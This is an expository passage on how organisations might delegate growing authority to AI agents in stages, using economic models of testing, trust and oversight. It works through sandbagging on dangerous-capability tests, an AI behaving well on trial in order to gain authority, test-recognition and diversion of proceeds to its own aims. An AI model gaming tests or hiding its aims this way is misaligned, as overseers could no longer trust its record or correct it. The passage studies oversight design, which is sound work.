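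risk = uncertainty × (1 + recent change in beliefs) × expected loss.

Suppose a bad market would cost 20, and the organisation thinks good and bad markets are equally likely. If the AI agrees, uncertainty is at its maximum of 1, beliefs haven't changed, and the measure is 10. If the AI reports a 99 percent chance of a good market, the measure drops to about 0.03. An overconfident AI can therefore gain influence by making the situation look safe. A separate score for past reliability should correct this, but only after the organisation has seen the AI's errors.

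Dixon's rule estimates the hidden state of the market. The model doesn't include the AI's aims, so the rule would reward an honest AI and one that gave good advice only to gain influence in the same way.

### When the AI wants the next stage

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian 2026) models an AI that can have private information, take hidden actions and care about its future authority. The designer commits at the start to rules for how the AI's record will affect its permissions and rewards.

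In one of Tian's examples, the best contract restricts the AI most at the beginning. Only the AI knows how much it values control, and the designer can charge it for control. Like Sappington's principal, who asked for less output in poor states, she gives most AIs less control than she would if she knew how much they valued it, which makes understating that value less tempting. The AI's initial value gradually becomes a poorer guide to how much it values control now, so the designer has less reason to restrict it. If 80 percent of the initial value carries over each period, this restriction shrinks to 41 percent of its original size by the fifth period and 13 percent by the tenth. The AI's control may still rise and fall, because its value changes and the available rewards may be too weak to get it to use its control as the designer wants.

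Here the designer delegates gradually to avoid leaving the AI an agency rent, not to guard against errors or betrayal. The same calculation places no such restriction on the AI that initially values control most. Exempting that AI makes sense if it values control because it can do useful work with it, as Tian assumes, but would be dangerous if it wanted control for its own purposes.

Another of his examples shows how using a test result to make later decisions can distort the test. A designer tests an AI's ability and is less likely to deploy it if it scores higher, as might happen in a test for dangerous abilities. The AI can score below its true ability but not above it. Suppose its true ability is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, it values deployment at 0.5, and its discount factor is 0.9. If every extra 0.1 on the test lowers its chance of deployment by 4 percentage points, it will aim for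 a score of 0.62. If the designer commits to ignoring half of all scores at random, it will aim for 0.71. It shows its full ability only if she commits to ignoring every score, which prevents her from using the result to decide whether to deploy it.

An AI that placed no value on deployment would score 0.8 whatever the designer planned. So test results are more trustworthy when an AI doesn't care about authority, but the promise of more authority can't motivate it. An AI that does care can also distort its results in the other direction, because if good behaviour brings more authority, it has a reason to behave better on trial than it would afterwards.

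### Tests the AI cannot tell from real work

A principal could reduce this distortion by preventing the AI from knowing when she is testing it. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 proposal by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen to place an AI in situations that might be real or tests. If the AI can't remember earlier tests and the principal can run enough of them, she can reach the first-best outcome. Some hostile AIs eventually reveal themselves, and the others behave well to avoid detection.

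In a simplified version, the principal runs 99 tests before giving the AI one real task that looks exactly the same. An AI that kept count of the tests could behave well 99 times and then betray her. Without that memory, it can only choose a single probability of misbehaving, which applies to every test and to the real task. If that probability is high, the AI will probably fail a test, but if it is low, the AI will probably do the real task honestly. Its best choice is 1 percent, which gives it only a 0.37 percent chance of passing every test and then betraying her.

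The principal needs many more tests than real tasks. If the same 99 tests come before 1,000 real tasks, an AI that misbehaves 0.24 percent of the time has a 72 percent chance of passing the tests and then betraying the principal at least once. To keep that chance below 1 percent whatever the AI does, she would need about 36,000 tests.

Convincing tests also become harder to set up as an agent's authority grows. A principal can invent an email that needs a reply more easily than she can simulate a month in charge of a company, with customers, banks and staff who respond to each decision. The tests are therefore likely to be least realistic at the stage where a mistake would do the most harm.

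### Does a good record predict conduct with more power?

More authority usually changes the decisions an AI faces. Herrmann and colleagues call the range of problems and options open to an agent its *reach*, and they treat the effect of reach as separate from the agent's values and accuracy. Suppose a principal makes 20 a month on her own. An AI with greater reach finds opportunities worth 60 and diverts a third of the proceeds to aims she doesn't share, leaving her 40. She gains by delegating even though the AI is misaligned. If still more authority gives the AI opportunities to divert 50 of the 60, she is left with 10. This can happen without any change in the AI's aims, because with less authority it had no chance to divert so much.

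An AI agent's record is most useful when the next stage consists of more of the same work. If an agent has processed 10,000 refunds of up to $50, its record is good evidence of how it will handle the next thousand such refunds, but weaker evidence of how it will handle refunds of $5,000 and very little evidence of whether it should set the refund policy.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest distinctions that could help define the stages. They argue that tasks with irreversible effects, such as sending an email or deleting a database, need stricter controls than reversible ones, such as drafting the email, and that tasks with easily verified results require less trust than open-ended research. They also want oversight to vary with the task and the circumstances, and trust to match what the AI can do.

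On this view, an organisation might first let an AI draft emails, then let it send them after an hour's delay in which a person can cancel, and only later let it send them immediately. The middle stage provides evidence about which messages the AI would send while most mistakes are still reversible. Moving straight from drafting to immediate sending would remove that protection when the AI first has to decide whether to send a message.

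The amount of authority each stage gives an AI also depends on the AI's speed. With a limit of $50 per transaction, an AI that makes 1,000 transactions a day could spend $150,000 before a review three days later. The principal needs a limit on total spending as well as on each transaction.

Supervisors may also check a smaller share of an AI agent's actions as its authority grows. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents an expert can oversee reliably without excessive fatigue. A person who can carefully review 200 actions a day can check everything done by an agent that takes 200, but only one action in fifty if the agent takes 10,000. The agent may then have a clean record at the later stage only because nobody reviewed its bad decisions.

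An AI may also pass work to other systems. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings and harms can spread quickly through a chain of agents if each one carries out any instruction that breaks no explicit rule. A limit on the first system therefore has to cover everything it delegates, and that system's good record is no evidence about an untested system further down the chain.

They think most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden aims, but they cite research in which models, in controlled settings, deliberately underperformed in evaluations or recognised that they were being evaluated. This research does not show how often deployed systems behave this way, but it makes a clean test record weaker evidence than it would be for a system that could not recognise a test. They also expect hidden aims to become a bigger problem as agents act on behalf of many different people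 and organisations.

### How AI agents differ from employees

In some ways, staged delegation is easier with AI than with people. Tian distinguishes what an AI can do from what the designer authorises it to do. A company can tell an employee not to use a database, but it can withhold the database from an AI. It can also log the AI's actions, repeat the same test under many conditions, and test thousands of copies at once, so a trial that would take years with an employee may take a day.

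However, copies of one model are likely to share its faults. Suppose each of 100 employees has an independent 1 percent chance of being untrustworthy. A company that promotes all of them can expect one bad manager. If it instead gives authority to 100 copies of a model with a 1 percent chance of being untrustworthy, the expected number is still one, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 are bad. In that case, the colleagues who might have stopped a bad manager would have the same fault. The principal should therefore treat adding copies as a separate stage and watch the first few at work before she adds the rest.

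The principal also learns less from the good results of thousands of copies than she might expect from their number if all the copies faced similar situations. A fault that appears only during a banking crisis will stay hidden in every copy until a crisis occurs.

An employee's record normally stays with the person, but a developer can replace the model behind an AI agent overnight. Suppose a long trial has reduced the chance that a system is faulty from 10 percent to 1 percent. The developer then releases an update, and the principal thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it has changed the system enough to make the old record irrelevant. The chance of a fault rises to

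0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

If she grants full authority only when the chance that the system is faulty is at most 1 percent, she has to reduce its authority after the update and test it again. If faulty systems err in 2 percent of tasks, as before, another 52 tasks without an error would be enough, compared with 119 for a new system. If updates arrive more often than the system can complete those tasks, it will never regain full authority under this rule.

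The principal may be able to avoid this by keeping the old version at work while she tries out the new one with less authority. She can run both on the same tasks and compare what they decide before the new version's decisions take effect, which is rarely possible with an employee and a successor. But this works only if the provider keeps the old version available, which a customer who rents the model usually doesn't control.
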